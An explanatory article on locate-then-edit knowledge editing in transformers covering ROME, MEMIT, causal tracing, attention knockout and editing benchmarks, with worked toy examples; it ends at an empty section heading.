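# Editing facts in language models at the level of hidden states and neurons

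## How a transformer recalls a fact and how a whole layer is edited

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model by altering some of its weights, without retraining it. Language models learn many facts from their training text, and some of these are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few of them is prohibitively expensive, and plain fine-tuning on the corrected sentence tends to change unrelated answers too. Editing methods are meant to make the model give the new answer, even when a user words the question differently, while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

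Some methods for editing facts leave the weights alone and keep corrections in an external memory or in the prompt, and others train a second network to predict the weight change. Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that carry a fact and change only those. The best known are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), both from 2022. ROME rewrites a whole weight matrix in one layer, and MEMIT does this in several layers. Two later methods, PMET and FiNE, are finer-grained. PMET separates two internal signals that MEMIT treats as one, and FiNE changes only about twenty neurons for each fact. All four methods start from much the same account of how a transformer, the network architecture behind these models, gets from a question to an answer.

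### From prompt to answer

The literature writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the FiNE paper, uses the example (the Olympic Games, next host city, Tokyo). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with a new one, $o^*$, here Los Angeles. Triples have a direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the ROME paper, points out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits.

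Now take the prompt "The next host city of the Olympic Games is". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let every word here be one token, for simplicity. That gives nine positions, with the subject ending at the eighth ("Games"). The model looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that turns up in most of the editing experiments below, this vector has 4,096 entries. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each of GPT-J's 28 layers adds to it:

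$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $h^l$, the layer hidden state, is the stream leaving it. The term $a^l$ is the output of attention, which moves information between positions. For the position "is", attention weights that position and each earlier one by how well their vectors match, then adds up information from them in those proportions. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, and no position can draw on a later one. The term $m^l$ is the output of the feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each position separately. Each of these two outputs, $a^l$ and $m^l$, is a component hidden state. In GPT-J, attention and the FFN both read $h^{l-1}$, whereas in the older GPT-2 XL the FFN reads the stream after attention has added its output. The sum has the same form in both models.

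After the last layer, $L$, the model uses only the vector at the ninth position to predict the next word. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix $W_u$, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get one score per token. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "Tokyo" has the highest probability, the model continues the sentence with it.

Since every layer only adds, the final vector is one long sum:

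$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

Editing methods rely heavily on the fact that a change to one FFN output is added to the residual stream as a vector and stays there. Later layers also take the changed stream as input, so their outputs change too.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and restores one internal state at a time, and found that the FFNs of the middle layers matter most at the last token of the subject. They hypothesise that these FFNs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's stored properties to the stream, and that attention in higher layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. On this account, the model has retrieved information about host cities by the time it has processed "Games", and attention later moves that information to "is", where the model predicts "Tokyo".

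### The feed-forward network as a memory

An FFN consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$m = W_{out}\, q, \qquad q = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(x)\big)$$

The vector $x$ is the FFN's input, and $\gamma$ is layer normalisation, which rescales it. $W_{in}$ projects the result up to a longer vector, $\sigma$ suppresses negative entries, and $W_{out}$ projects back down to the width of the residual stream. The longer vector typically has four times as many entries as the stream (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In GPT-J, it has 16,384 entries in each layer. Newer models such as LLaMA have a third matrix that gates the activations, but the projection back down is the same.

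Each entry of $q$ belongs to one neuron. Neuron $i$ has an input pattern (row $i$ of $W_{in}$), an activation $q_i$ that measures how strongly the current input matches this pattern, and an output vector $w_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{out}$). The FFN's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each scaled by its activation:

$$m = \sum_i q_i\, w_i$$

Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), observed that this is almost exactly the formula of a key-value memory, which compares a query with stored keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. The only difference is that the FFN does not normalise its coefficients to sum to one. They conjectured that each neuron's key captures some pattern in the input text, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. For example, a neuron's key might match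 mentions of large sporting events and its value might raise the scores of host cities, though real neurons seldom have such clear roles.

ROME and MEMIT adopt the memory view in a different form, and the word "key" changes its meaning with it. For Geva and colleagues a key belongs to one neuron. For Meng and colleagues the key is the entire activation vector $q$, all 16,384 entries at once, and the value is the entire output $m$. The matrix $W_{out}$ then acts as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s: given many keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, a single matrix $W$ can store all the pairs approximately if it makes $Wk_i$ close to $v_i$ for every $i$, with the smallest total squared error. No single neuron holds a fact in this version. To change a fact is to change what the matrix returns for one key. (Neither kind of key has anything to do with the "keys"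 inside attention.)

### ROME: one fact, one matrix

ROME edits $W_{out}$ in a single layer, which is layer 5 for GPT-J. It needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that encodes the new fact.

For the key, the algorithm runs the model on short random texts that end in the subject, reads off the activation vector at the subject's last token each time, and averages:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

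The $x_j$ are the random prefixes, and $k(\cdot)$ is the activation vector $q$ at the chosen layer. In the original experiments, the model generated 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens. Averaging over the prefixes makes the key depend less on the text before "the Olympic Games". The relation, "next host city", is not used to compute the key.

The value comes from an optimisation that leaves the weights untouched. The algorithm replaces the FFN's output at the subject's last token with a free vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

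$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\Big(P_{m:=z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\Big\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\Big)$$

The first term is small when the model, with $z$ in place, gives "Los Angeles" a high probability after the prompt $p$. The second term grows as the altered model's predictions diverge from the original model's on a prompt $p'$ of the form "The Olympic Games is a", to guard against changing what kind of thing the subject is. The $z$ that minimises the objective is $v_*$.

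Now the matrix has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. This constrained least-squares problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$W$ is the old matrix and $\hat W$ the new one. The residual $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the desired output and the present one. The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, and $C = KK^T$ summarises them. Nobody has a list of those keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from the model's activations on Wikipedia text. Multiplying out $\hat W k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It still changes every entry of $W_{out}$, which Pan and colleagues count as about 67 million modified parameters for GPT-J.

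A layer with only two neurons and a two-dimensional stream shows what $C$ is for. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that it returns every key unchanged, and let the old keys be $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $k_*$ stands for the Olympic Games and $v_*$ for the value that produces "Los Angeles". At present $Wk_* = (1,1)$, so the residual is $(2,0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $1.25$, hence $\Lambda = (2,0)/1.25 = (1.6,\,0)$. The new matrix is

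$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and $\hat W k_* = (3,1)$, exactly the target. The old keys have not escaped, though. The output for $(2,0)$ has moved to $(2.8,\,0)$ and the output for $(0,1)$ to $(1.6,\,1)$, a total squared error of $0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2$. Had the calculation ignored $C$ and used the identity in its place, the new matrix would also have hit the target, but the old outputs would have moved by 2 and by 1, for a total of 5. So $C$ steers the change away from directions that existing keys use heavily.

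The edit changes the output for a key $k$ in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk$. If this product is zero, as it is for $(4,-1)$ in the example, the output does not change. Other subjects are therefore likely to get the new answer by mistake if their keys resemble the edited subject's key.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) makes thousands of edits at once by replacing ROME's exact constraint with a compromise over the whole batch and spreading the changes across several layers.

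Let the columns of $K_0$ be the old keys and those of $M_0$ their values, and let $K$ and $M$ hold the keys and values for the new facts. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over both sets. Its derivation supposes that pretraining has already left the original matrix $W$ at the least-squares optimum for the old pairs, which in the language of normal equations reads $WK_0K_0^T = M_0K_0^T$. The edited matrix $W + \Delta$ must satisfy the corresponding equation for old and new pairs together:

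$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = M_0K_0^T + MK^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $M_0$, and solving for $\Delta$ leaves

$$\Delta = R\,K^T\,(C + KK^T)^{-1}$$

The matrix $R = M - WK$ contains the residuals, one column per new fact. $C = K_0K_0^T$ has the same role as in ROME, and MEMIT also estimates it from sample text, but with a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets how much the old associations weigh against the new ones (15,000 for GPT-J). The starting assumption is made for convenience, since pretraining minimises errors in predicting the next token and doesn't guarantee that each $W_{out}$ ends up at this particular optimum.

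Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), describe the two methods as versions of one objective, to preserve old outputs and memorise new ones. ROME makes memorisation an equality that must hold, and MEMIT makes it one more squared error to keep small. The toy layer shows the difference. With the same $C$, $k_*$ and $v_*$, the MEMIT formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}2/9&8/9\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

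so the output for the Olympic Games moves from $(1,1)$ to about $(2.11,\,1)$, a little over half of the way to the target. In return the total error on the old keys is about 0.99, against 3.2 with ROME. A larger $\lambda$ shifts the balance further towards the old facts. Meng and colleagues varied it on GPT-J and saw locality and fluency climb while edit success and generalisation fell, with the best overall score near $\lambda = 10^4$.

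The second change is that MEMIT edits a range of critical layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and sets its target at the last of them. For each fact $i$, it finds a vector $z_i$ that makes the model produce the new object when $z_i$ replaces the hidden state $h_i^L$ at the subject's last token, where $L$ now denotes the last critical layer. ROME optimises the output of one FFN, whereas MEMIT optimises the whole residual stream after layer $L$, including what attention and earlier layers have added. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, say that both methods optimise the hidden state, but the equations in the ROME paper use the FFN output.

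MEMIT then works upwards through the range. At layer $l$ it asks the FFN to supply the share

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

of the gap that remains, applies the formula for $\Delta$ to that layer's $W_{out}$, and runs the model again to measure the new gap before going on to the next layer. At layer 3 the denominator is 6, so the layer receives a sixth of the gap. Layer 4 receives a fifth of the remaining five sixths, which is again a sixth of the original, and so on up to layer 8, which takes whatever is left. If every layer delivers what the formula asks of it, all six contribute equally, hence the name "even spreading". PMET later replaced the denominator with its square root. The reason for spreading at all is an earlier observation that edited models are more robust when individual parameters change less, and in the MEMIT experiments editing more layers did improve edit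 success, generalisation and locality together.

### What the measures measure

An edit that works on the exact prompt may still fail when the prompt is reworded, change the model's answers about other facts, or make its writing worse. Researchers therefore score these outcomes separately. The table applies the main measures to the Olympic example.

| Measure | Test prompt | Desired answer after the edit |
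|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The next host city of the Olympic Games is | Los Angeles |
| Generalisation | Which city will host the Olympic Games next? | Los Angeles |
| Portability | Is the next Olympic Games hosted in Tokyo? | No |
| Other-relation locality | How often are the Olympic Games held? | Every 4 years, as before |
| Other-subject locality | The host city of the 2025 World Athletics Championships is | Tokyo, as before |

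Edit success is also called efficacy or reliability, though PMET's "reliability" includes generalisation too. Edit success has two definitions. The stricter one requires the new object to be the model's most probable answer, while the looser one requires only that it be more probable than the original object ($P[o^*] > P[o]$). Suppose an edit is meant to change Tokyo to Los Angeles, and the edited model gives Paris 30%, Los Angeles 2% and Tokyo 1%. The edit succeeds on the looser definition and fails on the stricter one. Generalisation is measured by applying the same test to paraphrases of the prompt.

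Teacher forcing can also make an edit look more successful than it is when the answer is longer than one token. "Los Angeles" takes two tokens, and an evaluator who uses teacher forcing supplies "Los" before testing whether "Angeles" comes next, even if the model would never have started with "Los". When He, Song and colleagues (2025) let models generate their answers freely in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, methods that edit parameters performed poorly, so high success rates in this literature are best read with caution.

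Portability measures whether the consequences of an edit follow. Pan and colleagues report it in three parts: whether the new fact holds under an alias of the subject, whether it carries over to statements it logically affects, and whether the model can use it in a further step of reasoning. *UniEdit* (2025) extends this with a benchmark that tests how far an edit's effects spread along chains of connected facts, drawn from knowledge graphs in 25 domains.

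Fluency checks for a common kind of damage, in which the model repeats the new object over and over. It is a weighted sum of two entropies of the generated text,

$$-\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_k f_2(k)\log_2 f_2(k) + \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_k f_3(k)\log_2 f_3(k)\Big)$$

where $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the relative frequencies of two-word and three-word sequences. Varied text scores high, and "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles" scores low. On the scale that the papers use, unedited GPT-J reaches 622.4, and Meng and colleagues measured 293.9 after fine-tuning it on 10,000 new facts. The measure is blunt. ROME barely lowers it, yet when 15 volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from a constrained form of fine-tuning, they tended to find ROME's less fluent.

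Locality, also called "specificity", measures whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. Other-subject locality tests the same relation with different subjects, and other-relation locality tests the same subject with different relations. KnowEdit, a benchmark described below, adds a "forgetfulness" test for relations with several correct objects, such as the languages a person speaks. It checks whether adding or changing one object leaves the others intact. Locality scores mean little without edit success, because a method that changes nothing preserves every other fact. In the MEMIT experiments, MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change, kept 83.0% other-subject locality through 10,000 edits of GPT-J, but its edit success was 15.7%, about the same as the unedited model's.

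### What the benchmarks test

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, contains 21,919 false facts. They are deliberately false because a model gives such statements low probability before editing, so a success can't come from something it had already partly learned. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. It has two paraphrases, each preceded by an unrelated sentence (such as "It is found in the Indomalayan realm"), and ten locality prompts about other men who are linebackers, including Clay Matthews Jr. and Mike Curtis. If the model now calls them goaltenders too, the edit has changed facts it should have left alone. CounterFact scores all these prompts with the looser test, which compares the probabilities of the new object and the true one.

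The layer-wise methods do well by these measures. With single edits to GPT-J, ROME reached 99.9% edit success and 99.1% generalisation, and locality for other subjects fell only from 83.0% to 78.9%. But ROME does not scale to many edits. In the MEMIT experiments it began to degrade at 32 successive edits, and after 10,000 all three scores were near 50%. After the same number of edits, MEMIT had 98.9% edit success, 88.6% generalisation and 73.7% locality. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but had slightly lower locality, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's hard equality constraint.

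The second benchmark, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), is an older question-answering dataset. Its tests use the stricter definition of success, and each record has one paraphrase and one locality question on an unrelated subject. In a record that Li and colleagues reproduce, the edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended, and the locality question is who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. The edit is unlikely to affect the answer to such an unrelated question. On GPT-2 XL, every editor in the ROME paper scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on the locality questions, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is not a sensitive measure of damage. It does drop when a model is severely damaged, as when ROME's score fell to 0.9% after 10,000 edits of GPT-J.

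KnowEdit, from *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), combines six datasets, three of which Pan and colleagues used to test FiNE. One has counterfactual edits from Wikidata, one has recent facts from Wikidata, and the last is a version of zsRE. They add the portability tests, and their locality prompts, unlike CounterFact's, almost always keep the subject and change the relation. Prompts with a different subject make up 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.0% of the three sets. A good locality score on CounterFact is therefore very little evidence of good locality on KnowEdit, and vice versa.

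The second kind is the harder test for ROME and MEMIT, probably because their keys represent only the subject. A question about how often the Olympic Games take place has the same last subject token as a question about the next host, so it produces much the same key and the edited matrix returns the altered value. ROME's drift penalty protects one prompt of this sort, "The Olympic Games is a", but not the others. Pan and colleagues argue that the construction of CounterFact and similar datasets hid this weakness.

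## Tracing a fact through attention, feed-forward and residual paths

ROME and MEMIT both use causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing changes a model's activations but not its weights, so it directly tests only whether a hidden state carries the information an answer needs. It doesn't directly test whether a particular weight matrix stores that information, or whether changing that matrix makes a good edit. A layer that stands out in a trace therefore isn't automatically a good place to edit. The weights that supplied the information may sit in an earlier layer, and even where a matrix does store a fact, changing a different one may work just as well.

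### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves the hidden state at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer. The other words stay as they were, but the model has lost much of the information about which building the prompt concerns.
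3. In the restoration run, the subject is again noisy, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state, at one position and one layer, with its saved clean value. The model then computes everything downstream from this mixture of clean and corrupted states.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the damage that the noise does, and the indirect effect of a state is the part of the damage that restoring this state undoes:

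$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^l}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one state raised it to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4. Repeating the restoration for every layer and position maps where the information needed for "Seattle" is.

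Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes correctly. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and they drew it ten times for each statement. On average, it reduced the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring one layer's hidden state at the subject's last token helped most at layer 15 (counting from zero), where it recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points of this loss. They call this region the early site. They also found a late site, in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, which is expected because restoring the final layer's hidden state there restores the whole prediction.

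Individual facts vary a good deal around the averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the subject's last token for each statement, the average probability rose to 19.5%, or 11 points above the corrupted run. No single layer does as well across all the statements, so the best layer must differ between facts. The last token isn't always the decisive one, either. In the trace for "Windows Media Player", the information about the manufacturer comes from "Windows", and the model's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric doesn't depend on "Electric".

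Tracing a layer's hidden state can't show whether attention or the FFNs supplied the information, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of each component. Restoring a single FFN or attention output had a negligible effect, so they had to restore ten consecutive layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring ten FFN outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring a window of attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability of the correct token to 16.5%.

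Restoring a clean state at a low layer changes the input to all the layers above it, so the effect might come from information already in the state or from what later FFNs add in response. To separate these two sources, Meng and colleagues recorded the FFN outputs at the chosen token during the corrupted run and held them at those values while restoring a clean state. The clean state could still affect the answer through the residual stream and attention, but not through the FFNs at its own position. With the FFN path severed in this way, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

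This result fits the hypothesis that FFNs in the middle layers retrieve the subject's properties. It is also the strongest evidence from tracing that these FFNs store facts. However, severing them shows only that the model needs what they compute. It doesn't show that the matrix in layer 17, for example, stores the location of the Space Needle.

The pattern also varies between models. GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX have the same two sites, but attention in the first layers contributes more visibly at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues thought that attention weights might store more of the facts there, or that these models, having fewer layers, must combine the words of the subject's name in just one or two layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more than the FFN at this position in models based on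 Qwen, a more recent family. It blocks each module's output directly, on the grounds that the earlier method doesn't suppress attention's influence enough. ROME and MEMIT take their keys from this position, so evidence for the FFN account from GPT-2 XL may be a poor guide to newer models.

### Blocking attention to see how the answer travels

Tracing shows where the information is but not how attention carries it from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. To study this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). Attention assigns each pair of positions a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so the later position gets no information from the earlier one in that layer.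 The information might already have moved in a lower layer, so they blocked several adjacent layers together, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

The experiment used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model, all of which the model answered correctly. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this had the most effect were earlier. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

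To find out what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if the state were the final vector, and looked at the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of these tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject's last token and stayed much lower at other positions.

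Geva and colleagues then set the outputs of ten consecutive FFNs to zero at this token. Removing early FFNs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, whereas removing attention cut it by less than 30%. In a prompt about the Olympic Games, the early FFNs would thus add related information, such as cities, sports and years, to the residual stream at "Games". They call this subject enrichment.

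The model still has to select one answer, and it does this mostly through attention. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output at the final position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for FFN outputs. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens promoted by the subject's state, so attention doesn't simply copy a finished answer from the subject. The heads use information about the relation, already present at the final position, to select one of the subject's many properties. When Geva and colleagues gave attention the subject's states from early layers, before enrichment had finished, extraction fell by up to half.

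On this account, recall has three steps. Early FFNs enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention then extracts the answer from the enriched representation. This account agrees with Meng and colleagues that the subject's last token is important, but it gives a larger role to the lowest FFNs and the attention heads.

Geva and colleagues examined the weight matrices of individual attention heads and found some that map a subject token directly to the right answer, placing it among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. These percentages are rough because the calculation applies each head to raw token embeddings instead of the processed states it receives in the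 model. Still, they suggest that attention weights, which ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged, hold part of the mapping from subject to answer.

### How the experiment shapes the trace

Researchers can hide the subject with random noise or with token replacement, which exchanges it for a similar subject with the same number of tokens, as when "The Colosseum is in" replaces "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored FFN outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original study, but the peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

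Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because the model never saw noisy embeddings in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on normal prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention. When noise is added to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When that "John" is replaced with "Mary", the heads work normally, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't say that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave a more concentrated trace than noise did.

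Meng and colleagues had checked their result with several other corruptions, including uniform noise, noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings, and noise on one extra token. The early site appeared in all of these checks, but when the noise had only a third of its usual standard deviation, the total effect was too small to trace. All of these checks used noise, so they don't address Zhang and Nanda's objection.

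The result also depends on the measure. An alternative to the answer's probability is the logit difference, the score of the correct answer ("Paris") minus the score of the answer to the replaced prompt ("Rome"). Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect only when noise was combined with logit difference.

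Another problem is that restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone, which suggests that the layers do not contribute independently. In GPT-2 XL, with noise and probability as in the original study, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues measured for FFNs are therefore the joint effect of ten layers, and give little reason to prefer any one of them.

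Even the wording of the prompt can move the peak. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper on a tool for inspecting edits, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location through GPT-2 XL with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These are a few chosen examples, not a statistical test, but ROME has to edit one layer for all three wordings.

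All these traces corrupt the subject. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the relation words and traced 1,207 statements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The important components now included higher FFNs and attention in the middle-to-upper layers. They conclude that models represent entities and relations separately. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) also traces relations but places them in the fifth FFN layer and edits there, so the two studies disagree on where relations are located.

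One would expect noise on different words to reveal a different location. If the relation is corrupted and the subject left intact, restoration shows where the model processes the relation. Zhang and Nanda make the same point about their sentences with names, where corrupting different tokens revealed different heads. Still, the result is a reason not to speak of "the" location of a fact, as if tracing the subject alone could find it.

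Wei and colleagues then edited facts from both the relation side and the entity side. With ROME on GPT-J, relation-side edits succeeded on 100% of relation prompts but only 31.0% of entity prompts. Entity-side edits succeeded on 100.0% of entity prompts and 91.4% of relation prompts, but on fewer rephrased relation prompts (74.5%). The two kinds of edit are clearly not interchangeable. It is much less clear whether these results are evidence of how the unedited model stores facts, because edits can succeed in places where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

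### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by making ROME edits at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to layer 17, where restoring FFN outputs had the largest effect. They took this as confirmation, but both peaks are averages over facts. If tracing locates facts, the agreement should also hold for individual facts. For example, a fact whose trace peaks at layer 5 should be easier to edit at that layer than a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18.

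Hase and colleagues examined this with 652 facts that GPT-J knows. Many of them had traces that peaked outside the layers that MEMIT edits, some at layers 1 to 3 and others at 16 to 20. (They count layers from one, so their layer 6 is ROME's layer 5.) For every fact they made ROME edits at nine layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability each edit achieved:

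$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P_{\text{original}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{original}}[o^*]}$$

They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, measured as a fraction of the total damage from the noise. At layer 6, the correlation was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

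ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28. Scores varied little within the other layers, and this ceiling effect could account for the missing correlation in this test. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of constrained fine-tuning, and they varied the task. In one variant, the edit had to erase the old fact, and in another, to strengthen it. Across all these conditions, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results for paraphrases and locality, on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

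Causal tracing was most closely related to editing success in a task called fact forcing, where the edit must make the model produce the *correct* answer when noise is added to the subject. This task is almost the same as what causal tracing does, and it has no practical use. Even so, with fine-tuning as the editor, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

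Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar in the ROME paper, that any of the middle FFNs could store any fact equally well. If that is right, the exact peak of a trace shouldn't matter much within that range. They based the conjecture partly on earlier work in which changing the order of layers made little difference. Hase and colleagues, however, cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which they say would make their own explanation surprising, and they leave the question open.

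A case from Benz and colleagues is at least compatible with overriding. Before editing, GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they multiplied the residual stream by the unembedding matrix after each layer, "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten tokens at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top token as early as layer 24. The edited model apparently reaches the new answer by a different route from the one that produced the old answer. This is a single example, and the edit succeeds by any measure based only on the output.

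A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited matrix stored the old fact. Tracing can also correctly locate where a state carries information without helping to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues still credit it with drawing attention to FFNs at the subject's last token. ROME does edit better there than at other tokens, though they note that nobody had checked this choice fact by fact either. They tested only short English prompts on models of up to six billion parameters. A few months later, Geva and colleagues gave the mismatch between tracing and editing as their reason for studying how models recall facts instead of where the facts are stored.

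### Rules may need more than one range of layers

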